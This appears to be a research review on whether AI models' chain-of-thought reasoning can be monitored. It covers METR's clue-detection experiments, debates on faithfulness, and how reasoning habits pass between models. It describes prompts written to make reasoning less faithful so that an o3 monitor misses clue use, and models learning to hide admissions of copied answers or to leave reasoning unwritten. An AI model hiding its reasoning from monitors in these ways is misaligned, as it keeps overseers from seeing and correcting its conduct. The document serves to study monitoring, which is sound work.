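METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that reasoning can be useful for detecting misbehavior even when it is an incomplete account. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B mathematics problems that the models had failed in ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. Some clues stated the answer, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a phrase and adding 4,002.

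METR required numerical answers because a lucky guess on a multiple-choice test can look like hidden use of a clue. When METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 multiple-choice questions without clues, the model got 52 wrong the first time and answered 16 of those correctly the second time. Anthropic's later hint study corrected for random guessing, but METR notes that a model may guess from only the two or three options it hasn't ruled out.

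METR also used a looser standard than Anthropic. Reasoning passed if it mentioned the clue or showed every major step in using it. A model could pass even if it wrote that the numbers came from a dream, as long as it then wrote out the calculation. In 21,272 attempts where the model needed written reasoning to use the clue, METR found only three that plausibly failed this standard.

A second model, o3, then tried to detect clue use from the problem, the reasoning and the answer, without seeing the clue. It caught 99.3% of the attempts that used a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of those that didn't. It caught about 99% even when the clue was so easy that the first model didn't need to write anything to use it. Specialists spent 119 hours writing prompts to defeat the tests. Their prompts made the reasoning less faithful on easy clues, but not on hard ones. The prompts were also odd, which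 made the reasoning look suspicious enough for o3 to catch.

These rates look less impressive when misconduct is rare. If 10 of 10,000 attempts involve it, a monitor with the same accuracy would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 380 attempts without misconduct. METR's setup may also have made detection easier than in practice, because METR instructed models in the prompts to use the clues, and used different kinds of prompt for the attempts with and without clues.

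METR's results for these models and clues don't depend on how the models were trained. Anthropic had exposed Opus 4's reasoning to the training signal, and the model still usually showed the steps it needed. This suggests that reasoning can be informative despite some exposure, although the extent of that exposure is unclear and training may never have penalized the use of clues. METR used only prompts to encourage concealment, so its results don't show what further RL would do. METR also warns that its findings may not apply to simple misconduct, such as letting an applicant's race affect the assessment of a résumé.

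### Kambhampati and colleagues: the text is not thought

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to calling intermediate tokens "thoughts" or "reasoning traces". They accept that the tokens improve performance but argue against reading them as an explanation of how the model reached its answer, because rewards typically depend only on the answer and don't ensure that the steps are valid. They also cite DeepSeek's efforts to make R1's text readable.

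There is good evidence that useful text can contain invalid reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested a model on school mathematics problems where a program could check the steps. The trace was invalid for 0.5% of correct answers on problems with 15 operations and 31.6% on problems with 23. Training on correct traces still substantially improved accuracy on problems unlike the training problems.

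*State over Tokens* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these findings. It treats the tokens as a record that carries the state of a computation from one step to the next, and this state need not match what the tokens mean in English. The model might use 740 as a stored value even if the sentence around it gives a bad explanation. Researchers could test this by changing the number and the explanation separately, without knowing how the model was trained.

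If training didn't reward a model's reasoning directly, it put little pressure on the reasoning to look harmless, as Korbak and colleagues argue. Kambhampati and colleagues start from nearly the same premise and conclude that training also put no direct pressure on the reasoning to be accurate. Outsiders can't verify the premise for a closed model, which weakens both arguments somewhat. If the developer did reward individual steps, the steps might be more valid, or just more convincing to the grader.

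The two groups also disagree about how much pretraining matters. Korbak and colleagues expect models to use words roughly as people do because they learned them from human text. Palod and colleagues' maze model, part of the same research program as *Position*, was not trained on human text and had a vocabulary of only 944 tokens. We therefore can't infer from its failures whether a model trained on human language keeps the ordinary meaning of its words. Kou and colleagues found that "wait" followed errors more selectively after RL, which suggests that such words carry at least some information.

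### How reasoning habits pass between models

A model whose reasoning was never graded can still inherit habits from one whose reasoning was. Suppose a faulty grader penalizes model A for admitting that it copied an answer, and its admission rate falls from 80% to 20%. The developer fixes the grader, then uses A's traces in SFT for model B. B may start RL with an admission rate near 20%. If B's rewards depend only on answers and admissions don't affect those answers, nothing pushes the rate back up, and an audit of B's RL would find no problem.

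The effect could weaken gradually. If each new model inherited 80% of the previous model's loss of candor, about half the original loss would remain after three generations (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The real figure is unknown and probably depends on the traces, the filters and the amount of later training.

Developers do train models in this way. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI sometimes uses outputs from earlier models in SFT. Anthropic used older Claude traces for Mythos Preview. According to the forum discussion *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, Anthropic had also applied some pressure to the reasoning of models before the Claude 4.5 series. Outsiders have no measurement of how much this training reduced the models' candor.

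A model can also learn from traces to leave out some of its reasoning. Redwood Research suggests that Anthropic's starting traces may include cases where a model clearly did some reasoning without writing it down, and that this habit could spread to other tasks. A commenter on Redwood's review of OpenAI's accidental grading says a model might learn even from candid traces that its reasoning should look nice, but guesses that this matters little if the SFT comes before RL.

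Useful habits can pass from one model to another in the same way, and training on readable traces may help later models stay readable through RL. But a complete record would have to cover every model whose traces went into training, including other companies' models. Olmo 3, for example, was trained on traces from OpenAI's o4-mini.

### Why might Claude's reasoning differ from OpenAI's?

In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt guesses that Claude writes out less of its reasoning than OpenAI's models do, but he doesn't argue for this in detail. Such a difference could have several explanations, each of which depends on something outsiders don't know.

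| Possible explanation | What outsiders would need to know |
|---|---|
| Rewards for Claude's answers also shape its reasoning, because it doesn't separate the two sharply | How much the answer rewards changed the reasoning |
| Anthropic's pretrained model is stronger and needs written steps less | What each model could do without reasoning at each stage |
| Claude's starting traces already left out some reasoning | What those traces contained |
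| Earlier Claude models learned to write reasoning that pleased reward models | What those reward models read and rewarded |

Greenblatt proposed the first two in that post, and his remarks in Redwood's post on Anthropic's errors allow for the third. The grantmaker maxnadeau suggested the fourth in *That seems like a very nonstandard use of the term “Constellation”*. The fourth could also explain the third if traces from those earlier models went into later training.

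Outsiders can partly test whether Claude needs written steps less than other models do. With reasoning switched off, Claude Opus 4.5 did better than GPT-5.2 on Baherwani and colleagues' arithmetic test, which fits Greenblatt's explanation. But the newer GPT-5.5 solved nearly every problem, so any advantage Anthropic had was either temporary or limited to certain models.

The other three explanations are much harder to tell apart. Greenblatt expects that pressure on reasoning mainly reduces a model's tendency to write down steps it doesn't need. All three would therefore predict less open reasoning on easy tasks and a smaller difference on tasks where the model has to write down its steps. METR's finding that Claude nearly always showed the steps it needed for hard clues fits all three.

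Readability doesn't settle the question either. In the comments on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, one participant takes Claude's clear English as a sign that Anthropic applied pressure to its reasoning. Another thinks a good starting point for RL could also produce clear English, and objects that undisclosed pressure could explain any readable model, so no observation would count against that explanation.

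The disclosure of samples of o3's reasoning from before its safety training changed the debate. These samples contained far fewer of the repetitive strings, although their language had already drifted from ordinary English. Safety training had apparently made the reasoning harder to read, which surprised people on both sides.
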